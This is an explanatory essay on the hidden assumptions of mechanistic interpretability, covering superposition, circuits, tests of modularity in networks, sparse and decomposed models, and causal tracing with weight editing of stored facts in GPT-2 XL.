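# Hidden assumptions in mechanistic interpretability and how they shape which model behaviours get studied

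## What does mechanistic interpretability take for granted?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and the computations they perform. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but the training process sets its weights, often many billions of numbers. Developers can therefore measure what a model does on any prompt without knowing how it does it. The field took its present shape around 2020, in work on image classifiers, and most of it now concerns language models.

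Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms". They add that this work assumes that the internal components take on specific roles during training. Their definition also assumes that people can follow the algorithm once they have found it. Training rewards a network for accurate output, which does not guarantee that either assumption holds.

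### From text to activations

Most current studies concern transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. This first vector is the token's embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. For a given token, the stream after layer L is

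h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where h(0) is the embedding, and a(k) and m(k) are what the two blocks of layer k add. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every possible next token.

The first block in a layer, attention, consists of heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds information from their streams to the current token's stream in those proportions. Only heads move information between positions in the text.

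The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A second matrix then shortens the list to the width of the stream. The entries of the longer list are the neurons, and the number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation. Researchers also call the output of any other part an activation, whether it is one number or many.

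A transformer with no layers has only an embedding and an unembedding, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a full-sized model, this direct path remains as the contribution of h(0), and every head and every MLP adds a further term. Because these terms are summed, the final scores split into one piece for each part of the network, if we set aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

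This additive structure is a large part of why transformers look tractable, but the blocks are less separable than they may seem. Each block's output depends on the stream it receives, and therefore on every earlier block, so the computations can be thoroughly entangled even though their outputs are simply added together. Elhage and colleagues made the most progress on one- and two-layer models with attention blocks and no MLPs. They had much less success understanding MLPs and called their absence a major weakness of the work.

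### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is an obvious candidate for the basic part, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such natural axes, because rotating every vector in it and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no particular meaning.

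Many neurons seem to respond to one recognisable thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible relations.

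The usual solution is to study features instead of neurons. Features are properties that researchers assume the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. The term is used loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and circuit nodes among the things called features. When a feature lies along a direction, researchers measure how far an activation points that way by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products.

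Directions offer something that neurons cannot, which is room. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Take a layer with two neurons, and three features A, B and C, spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose that each active feature adds its direction to the layer's activation once.

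| Active features | Activation | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the reading of B should be zero but is −0.5. This error is called interference. It does no harm here because a ReLU applied after the reading turns −0.5 into zero, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0, 0. When A and B are both active, the readings still pick out the right two features, but at half their strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

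Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about three inputs in ten thousand. If each is active half the time, this happens on half of all inputs. The table also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise, since each neuron responds to more than one feature. The first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, while the second doesn't respond to A but goes up for B and down for C.

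Fitting more features than dimensions into a space is easier in high dimensions than a two-dimensional picture suggests. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*).

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that such arrangements can arise through training alone. Its small networks compressed a list of made-up features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then rebuilt the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with the matrix W and the offsets b learned in training. Given twenty features and five dimensions, a network trained on features that were nearly always active kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing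 in exactly opposite directions. Without the ReLU, it never stored the extra features, however rare they were. The experimenters had chosen the features themselves, so they could check which ones the network had stored. Researchers can't check a large language model this way, and how far the result carries over is still disputed.

### Circuits and the tools for finding them

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher believes carries out one task. A well-known example uses two attention heads in successive layers. The first head adds a record of the previous token to each token's stream. The second uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Ana Ruiz" appears early in a text and "Ana" turns up again, the two heads raise the score of "Ruiz". In a 2021 study of small transformers, Elhage and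 colleagues called the second kind of head an induction head. They found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected, since the second head needs the first head's output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the study of circuits into two lines of work. In one, researchers look for a minimal set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces a capability across a dataset of prompts. In the other, they trace features through the network on a single prompt to see how those features lead to the output.

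Three tools recur in both. Ablation removes or blanks a part of the model to see how behaviour changes. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to test its causal effect. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches one feature. The first two are interventions, and they establish that a behaviour depends on a part. That alone does not establish what the part does, because several accounts of its job can be consistent with the same effect, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026).

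### Three claims from 2020

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In*, which made three claims about neural networks.

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and modelled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even at the risk of being wrong.

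"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offers uneven support for its three claims. For the claim that features are the basic units of neural networks, the researchers had thousands of hours of work on individual neurons and seven lines of argument about curve detectors in InceptionV1. In one of these, they set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. For the claim that features connect to form circuits, they had a handful of worked examples. One was a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads its output over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which they gave as an example of superposition. For universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models, they had only what they called anecdotal evidence, such as similar curve detectors in several image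 models. They thought circuits research could continue if this claim proved false, but it would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

In the essay, Olah and colleagues offered their claims both as empirical statements about networks and as normative ones about how it is useful to understand them. Evidence that features are not fundamental would refute the empirical claim, but researchers could still describe networks in terms of features because they find the description useful. A hypothesis offered in both ways can therefore become a convention without anyone having confirmed it.

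Six years later, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) listed what they saw interpretability researchers assuming in practice. They were arguing for a mathematical theory of training, so they were describing interpretability partly from outside the field. Their informal list also has three items: activations encode the variables of the network's computation, which are the features; successive layers combine features in circuits; and the circuits together implement algorithms that can be described, at some level, in terms humans understand.

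The first two items are the claims of 2020 with little changed. Universality has gone. In its place stands an idea that *Zoom In* had attached to its first two claims as a rider, when it said that features and circuits can be "rigorously studied and understood". Simon and colleagues also give a more technical list of four assumptions, which they call core and often implicit:

- linear representability, meaning that features correspond to directions;
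- locality, meaning that features and circuits sit in particular subsets of the network's components;
- sparsity, meaning that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs;
- compositionality, meaning that complex computations are built up from simpler, modular ones.

### Four assumptions

The two lists overlap. Sorting their items by what a researcher has to believe before starting work, which neither list does, gives four assumptions.

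| Assumption | What it asserts | Nearest idea in Olah and colleagues | Nearest idea in Simon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The network divides into parts that people can understand largely one at a time | Features and circuits as separate objects of study | Compositionality |
| Localisation | A given behaviour depends mainly on a small, findable set of parts | Circuits, often of fewer than a dozen features | Locality |
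| Feature | Features are the units the network itself computes with | The first claim | Features as the variables of the computation; linear representability |
| Legibility | The mechanism has a description short and familiar enough for a person to follow | The rider to the first two claims | Algorithms that people can describe at some level |

Sparsity matters mostly because it makes the other assumptions workable, so the table doesn't give it a separate row. It limits interference between features in superposition and gives methods a property to search for.

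Each of the four assumptions could fail while others held, but they are easy to confuse because a successful circuit study seems to confirm them all at once. A network might divide cleanly into parts and still use thousands of them for every behaviour, in which case decomposition would hold but localisation would fail. Three attention heads might account for almost all of a behaviour even though nobody could describe in words what they compute. Features might be the network's real units and yet match no human idea. Bereska and Gavves take this possibility seriously enough to leave human concepts out of their definition of a feature.

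The reasons for holding these assumptions also differ. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps, which are breaking a network into simpler parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. If the first step fails, the other two can't be done. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues write that anyone hoping to reverse engineer networks needs "a property like decomposability", because it lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads. This need is a good reason to look for parts, but it isn't evidence that networks have them.

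### Stated, habitual and built in

A researcher can hold any of these assumptions in three ways, and which way they hold it strongly affects whether anyone notices when the assumption fails.

The most open way to make an assumption is to state it as a hypothesis. *Zoom In* presented its three claims this way, and *Toy Models of Superposition* did the same for superposition, with an experiment that could have counted against it. A stated hypothesis may well be wrong, but readers know it is being assumed and other researchers know what to test.

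An assumption can also be a working habit. Hu and colleagues observe that studies typically start from one favoured kind of object, such as the neuron, the feature or the attention head. When the method returns something promising, researchers tend to conclude that the phenomenon is organised at that level, without trying others. The same problem arises in neuroscience. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, analysts can exclude every cell that responds selectively to the details of an animal's task and still read those details from the combined activity of the remaining cells. Someone who examined cells one at a time would have placed the information in the selective cells and missed what the others carried. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to treat the choice of object as a hypothesis and to check it against the levels next to it. They do not conclude that studying single units is a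 mistake.

The third way is to build the assumption into a method. A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation as a sum of dictionary directions and is trained to use few of them, so it will return sparse directions for any network, even one that computes in some other way. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the training objective also rests on the assumption that sparser decompositions are easier to interpret, and they doubt that this holds once training pushes sparsity hard enough. The search for circuits is a milder case. A procedure that looks for the smallest set of components able to reproduce a behaviour will always find some set, but the size of that set can count against localisation if it is, for example, half the network.

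Only habits and built-in assumptions are hidden. Neither has to appear in a paper's text, and a reader who sees only the results may mistake either for a finding. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers, several of them landmarks of the field, stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. Activation patching, for example, supports a claim about a circuit only if the patched components account for every causal pathway and the patch does not activate a normally dormant one. None of the papers had a section setting out such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all.

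Lin and Liu also report that none of a larger set of thirty papers had such a section. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show what the body of a paper contains. Lin and Liu also picked the ten papers in the smaller audit by hand, so the counts are little evidence about the field as a whole. The smaller audit does support the claims that even prominent work often leaves readers to reconstruct its assumptions, and that how hidden an assumption is tends to be a matter of degree.

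An assumption can also begin as an explicit hypothesis and later become part of a method. In 2020, the idea that features are directions appeared as the first of three speculative claims, with a warning. Barez and colleagues still list it among hypotheses that are "not yet rigorously proven", but say that these hypotheses have shaped the field's choice of methods. Sparse autoencoders have the idea built into their architecture. A researcher who trains one on a language model and gets a million directions learns something about which directions reconstruct the activations well, but not whether the model computes with directions. Testing that requires a method that could also detect other structures, such as a curved surface in activation space or a pattern spread across several layers.

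## Does a network divide into parts with separate jobs?

A transformer is built from layers, heads and neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues warn against treating these as the network's real divisions. A computation can be spread across several heads, each of which may also take part in other computations. If a network does have parts with separate jobs, training must have produced them, and it isn't obvious why it would.

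### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the classic reason for expecting complex systems to have parts. In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In a building, one of his examples, heat spreads quickly through the air of a room and slowly through the walls, so over a few minutes an engineer can study each room on its own. Over a day the rooms affect one another, but by then each has a roughly even temperature, so a single number can describe it.

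Simon also offered an explanation for why such systems are common, which *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) restates. Complex things often form from the bottom up, with the strongest interactions first, as atoms bind into molecules before molecules form anything larger. In his parable, customers keep interrupting two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. One assembles each watch in a single run and has to start over after every interruption, while the other builds stable units of ten pieces and then joins the units. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per piece, the first finishes a watch on about 4 attempts in 100,000 (0.99^1000), and the second finishes a unit on about 90 attempts in 100 (0.99^10).

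Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error, so no group of neurons has to work on its own before another can rely on it. The usual training objective also doesn't penalise connections between groups. The watchmaker argument therefore gives little reason to expect parts in a trained network, though there may be other reasons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) suggest that when two skills share neurons, a training step that improves one will tend to disturb the other, which favours keeping them apart. Experiments are needed to establish whether this pressure is strong enough to produce separate parts.

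### Tests on small networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for near-decomposability in the weights alone. They treated each network as a graph, in which neurons are points and the size of a weight is the strength of the line between two points. An algorithm sorted the neurons into 12 groups, and a measure called the normalised cut scored the result:

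n-cut = sum over groups of (connection weight leaving the group) / (total connection weight of the group's neurons)

With 12 groups, the score runs from 0, when no connections cross between groups, to 12, when all of them do. Small networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so on average about 86% of a group's connection weight was on connections to other groups.

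Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some degree, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and checked whether the trained network scored lower (more clusterable) than its shuffled copies. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffles. A medium-sized classifier trained on smaller pictures usually did no better than its shuffles, unless training included both dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and pruning, which deletes small weights.

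They also built a task suited to a division of labour. Each network received two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half of the input separately before combining the results. These networks scored better than their shuffled versions by a wider margin than networks given two digits of the same class did, but their raw scores were no lower.

A network can be more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself and still be far from nearly decomposable. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same measure, calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". On one image dataset, five of the paper's ten networks were less clusterable than all of their own shuffles.

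Clusters in the wiring also need not correspond to jobs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for jobs directly by training a network, freezing its weights, and learning an on/off mask that kept only the weights needed for one subtask. They used these masks to test whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when a function recurs.

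The experimenters found some specialisation. In a network that could add or multiply, the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at the input and output. But in their simplest test, networks learned addition twice instead of reusing the same weights. Each network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The weights that the mask kept for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the second, the same as guessing. When the experimenters deleted those weights and kept all the others, accuracy on the second sum was still 94% in a feedforward network and 100% in a recurrent one.

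The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, which discourages sharing, but the recurrent network worked in steps and could have sent both sums through one adder. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it didn't because standard weights have to both transform data and route it to the right place, and learning to route two inputs to a shared adder may be harder than learning to add again. This kind of modularity is awkward for interpretability because, although the parts separate cleanly, a researcher could explain the first adder completely without knowing that there was a second.

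### Tests on language models

Those experiments used networks far smaller than today's language models, and later results are more favourable, though uneven. Han and colleagues studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying how much its activation changed between the prompts by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

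Tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9% in their top neurons, against 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When the team replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from the alternative prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the domain and 2.5% on tasks outside it. Neurons were also reused more than in the double-addition networks, since arithmetic problems in digits and in words used the same ones. Still, with an overlap of 12.9%, two tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons. The separation was also weaker in some domains. For social reasoning tasks, replacing the top neurons' activations cut accuracy by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

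*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) looked at three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found neurons that specialise in a language or in computer code, but none that specialise in an academic area. It measured how much of each neuron's average activity came from each of four areas, such as biomedicine or the humanities. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity come from a single area, even though a simple classifier could identify the area from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. When the categories were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, around 1% of neurons passed the 60% threshold. Silencing the 2% of neurons most selective for Chinese in the largest model raised its prediction error by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and 0.013 nats on English text.

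Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate parts form only where the training text was separate at the level of tokens, as Chinese is from code. They didn't vary the training data, so this remains a hypothesis, and it fits poorly with the findings of Han and colleagues, whose physical and social reasoning prompts were both in ordinary English. The choice of categories may explain much of the difference. Biology and history questions may both require a model to recall a fact and choose a letter, in which case they are the same job and wouldn't need separate parts.

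Whether researchers find parts can also depend on where they look. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to disrupt one task while sparing another. A score of zero meant that collateral damage cancelled any selective effect. Removing the neurons most selective for each task scored 0.00 in networks whose neurons used tanh, a smooth, saturating function, but removing neurons scored 0.59 in networks with a different neuron function. When the team first learned a rotation of the tanh networks' activation space and then removed directions instead of neurons, the score rose to 0.37. A more flexible transformation raised it to 0.47, so the tanh networks also had parts, but ones that didn't line up with neurons.

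Finding a separation is less surprising, however, when a method has more freedom to choose its axes. Saha and colleagues guarded against this in the recurrent networks by testing on held-out data and checking how each removal affected behaviour. In their language and vision models, they mostly checked whether inputs close together in one set of directions shared the expected property, such as meaning or grammatical form. That shows where information lies, but it is weaker evidence that the model handles the information separately. The method in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) offers even less protection. It divides a model's neurons into 10, 15 or 20 modules, as the researcher chooses, and gives them names such as "Programming" and "Writing". A programming module that appears in all three versions is interesting, but the number of modules is not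 evidence of how many parts the model has, because the researcher set it.

### The same picture from two different networks

All these tests look for order in networks that perform well, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance does not indicate internal order. They demonstrate this with networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour. The demonstration is unusually clear because the entire behaviour of a network, or of any neuron in it, can be seen in a single image.

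Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw almost the same picture of a skull but have little in common inside. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them. For the second, they gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull. The evolved network set up left-right symmetry in its early layers and had distinct neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one of its weights could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its last layer, and changing its weights only distorted the picture.

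Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. The double-addition networks were fractured but hardly entangled. Entanglement is the more serious problem for the decomposition assumption because it prevents researchers from studying one part at a time.

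Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was orderly along axes other than its neurons, as the tanh networks were. They tried another set of axes and still found disorder. They then changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's didn't.

That is a good answer for the skull, but it is much less secure for language models. A network that only ever draws one picture gains little from reusing anything, whereas a language model has to cover an enormous range of text with a limited number of weights. People also picked the images that the evolved network descends from, so human taste may account for some of its tidiness. For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a model from 2020, which could total pencils, pens and erasers but got the same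 sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. Two separate adding mechanisms could explain this, but so could many other things. The skulls do establish that two networks can behave alike and be organised quite differently, so a researcher can't infer one network's parts from another's just because their outputs match.

### Networks trained to have parts

Ordinary training may not divide a network into parts with separate jobs, but researchers can change the training to encourage this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did so with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which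 limits how many computations it can take part in.

To measure the effect, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well.

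The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Another circuit determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and this happened in both the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

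Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, and the team could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Some of the extra computation is needed because hardware and training methods were designed for dense networks. Some may also be needed because a network loses something useful when its parts are kept separate, in which case ordinary training would tend to mix them.

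In the direct comparison, the circuits in ordinary, dense models were 16 times larger, which suggests that these models are less separable than sparse ones, at least when the parts are neurons and single channels of the residual stream. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly concludes that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models.

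Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example worked less well. The experiment shows that a direction in the dense model affects its choice of quotation mark. It doesn't show that the dense model computes the choice in the same steps as the sparse one, and the two skulls are a reason not to assume so. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence, because it began as a prediction from the sparse circuit. Sparse models seem most useful for generating such predictions, which researchers then have to test on dense models.

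### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition keeps the ordinary network and tries to write its weights as a sum of simple pieces. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which qualifies the goal of finding a network's mechanisms with "if such mechanisms exist". *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called that method impractical because it required too much computation and was sensitive to settings. The replacement it introduced handled somewhat larger models, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

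The method rewrites each weight matrix W as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along one direction, v, and adds another direction, u, to the output in proportion. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token, and training reduces the number needed. The procedure also removes the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, and penalises any resulting change in the model's output.

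The procedure has to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces in many combinations, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the pieces together would wrongly count these two as unneeded, even though the model's answer depends on each. The procedure therefore tries random combinations and also searches for the ones that do the most damage.

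Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1%, at any one token. When they allowed the method half, twice or four times as many pieces, the number it used hardly changed. This suggests that the count reflects the network and not just the limit the researchers set. Many pieces had recognisable triggers, such as the word "it" or forms of the verb "to be". In the attention layers, most pieces spread over several heads, and removing just one piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

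The description loses a good deal of the original model's performance, though. The original's prediction error was 2.71. With each piece scaled by its estimated importance, the error rose to 2.99, a level the original had reached after 9% of its training computation. The results of the search for damaging combinations are more worrying. After 20 steps of search, the model's predictions had shifted moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing some combination of supposedly unneeded pieces severely disrupts the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since a thorough search can exploit faint interference that hardly ever matters in practice, but they have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough.

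They also openly assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it couldn't be decomposed at all. Their results support a loose form of this assumption, that a small fraction of the pieces does most of the computation at each token, but not the stronger claim that researchers can ignore the rest.

### Does complexity rule out parts?

Some critics think the search is misguided from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak nonlinear connections. Such systems resist reduction to simple mechanisms, which is why meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. They also argue that a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, could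 probably have been far smaller if a paragraph could capture what those weights do. They conclude that a short explanation will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend starting from high-level patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

The argument about size is persuasive against a short explanation of a whole model. Even the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needed about 10,000 pieces to cover its behaviour across many texts. The argument is less persuasive against explanations of single behaviours, which sometimes cover unusual cases too. Gao and colleagues predicted the failure on long lists from their account of a circuit.

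The comparison with weather is weaker than it seems, because meteorologists ignore molecules but still study storms and fronts, which are larger parts of the atmosphere. Herbert Simon claimed that complex systems often have parts of this kind. Complexity is therefore a reason to doubt that a network's useful parts are as small as neurons, but there may still be larger ones. The high-level approach also needs some separation, because changing a model's honesty through its activations is useful only if most of its other behaviour stays the same.

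In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford, replies to sceptics in general. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and he notes that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. If current approaches fail, he takes that as a reason to find better ones. He is more cautious about safety, where he says he still has no success story to point to.

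Potts is right that researchers can record every activation, repeat any run exactly and remove any component, and every test in this section relied on that access. But people didn't design the weights, and being able to see everything in a network doesn't guarantee that it has separate parts. Kumar and colleagues could view the complete behaviour of every neuron in the trained skull network, and they still found a patchwork rather than separate parts.

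## Does a behaviour have a location in the network?

Even if a network divides cleanly into parts, explaining one behaviour still requires finding the parts responsible for it. Researchers usually remove or change one part at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. This works when the behaviour depends on a few parts that nothing else can replace, but it can fail badly when other parts can take over.

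Suppose a model has two attention heads, A and B, that can each supply the answer to a question. Head A adds 4 to the answer's score. Head B comes later and adds 4 only if the answer is missing from the residual stream.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | – | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 |

Someone who tested the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved in the behaviour. Testing pairs would reveal the error here, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and nobody knows in advance how many heads can substitute for one another.

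Hu and colleagues describe a real case of this kind from neuroscience, in which activity on both sides of a mouse's brain predicted a movement it was about to make. When the experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move.

The claim that a part matters on these prompts is easily confused with the claim that the behaviour is located in that part. A part matters if changing it changes the output. The behaviour is located in the part if the part produces it in ordinary runs and little else does or could. In the toy model, head A alone produces the behaviour, yet it appears not to matter when ablated. A part can also matter without being where the behaviour is located. For example, unplugging a computer stops its spell checker, even though the spell checker is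 not in the plug.

### Tracing and editing facts

The best-known attempt to locate something in a language model concerns facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

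1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

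Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

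They tested this by editing the weights, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The MLP's neuron activations at the end of the subject's name form a key, k, and the researchers search for an output, v, that would make the model give a new answer. They then replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)bᵀ, where bᵀk = 1

so that W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. Many choices of b satisfy the condition, and ROME picks one that disturbs the output for other keys as little as possible.

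In a test on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about his work with "a fellow physician". Edits generalised best in the same middle layers that tracing had identified, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

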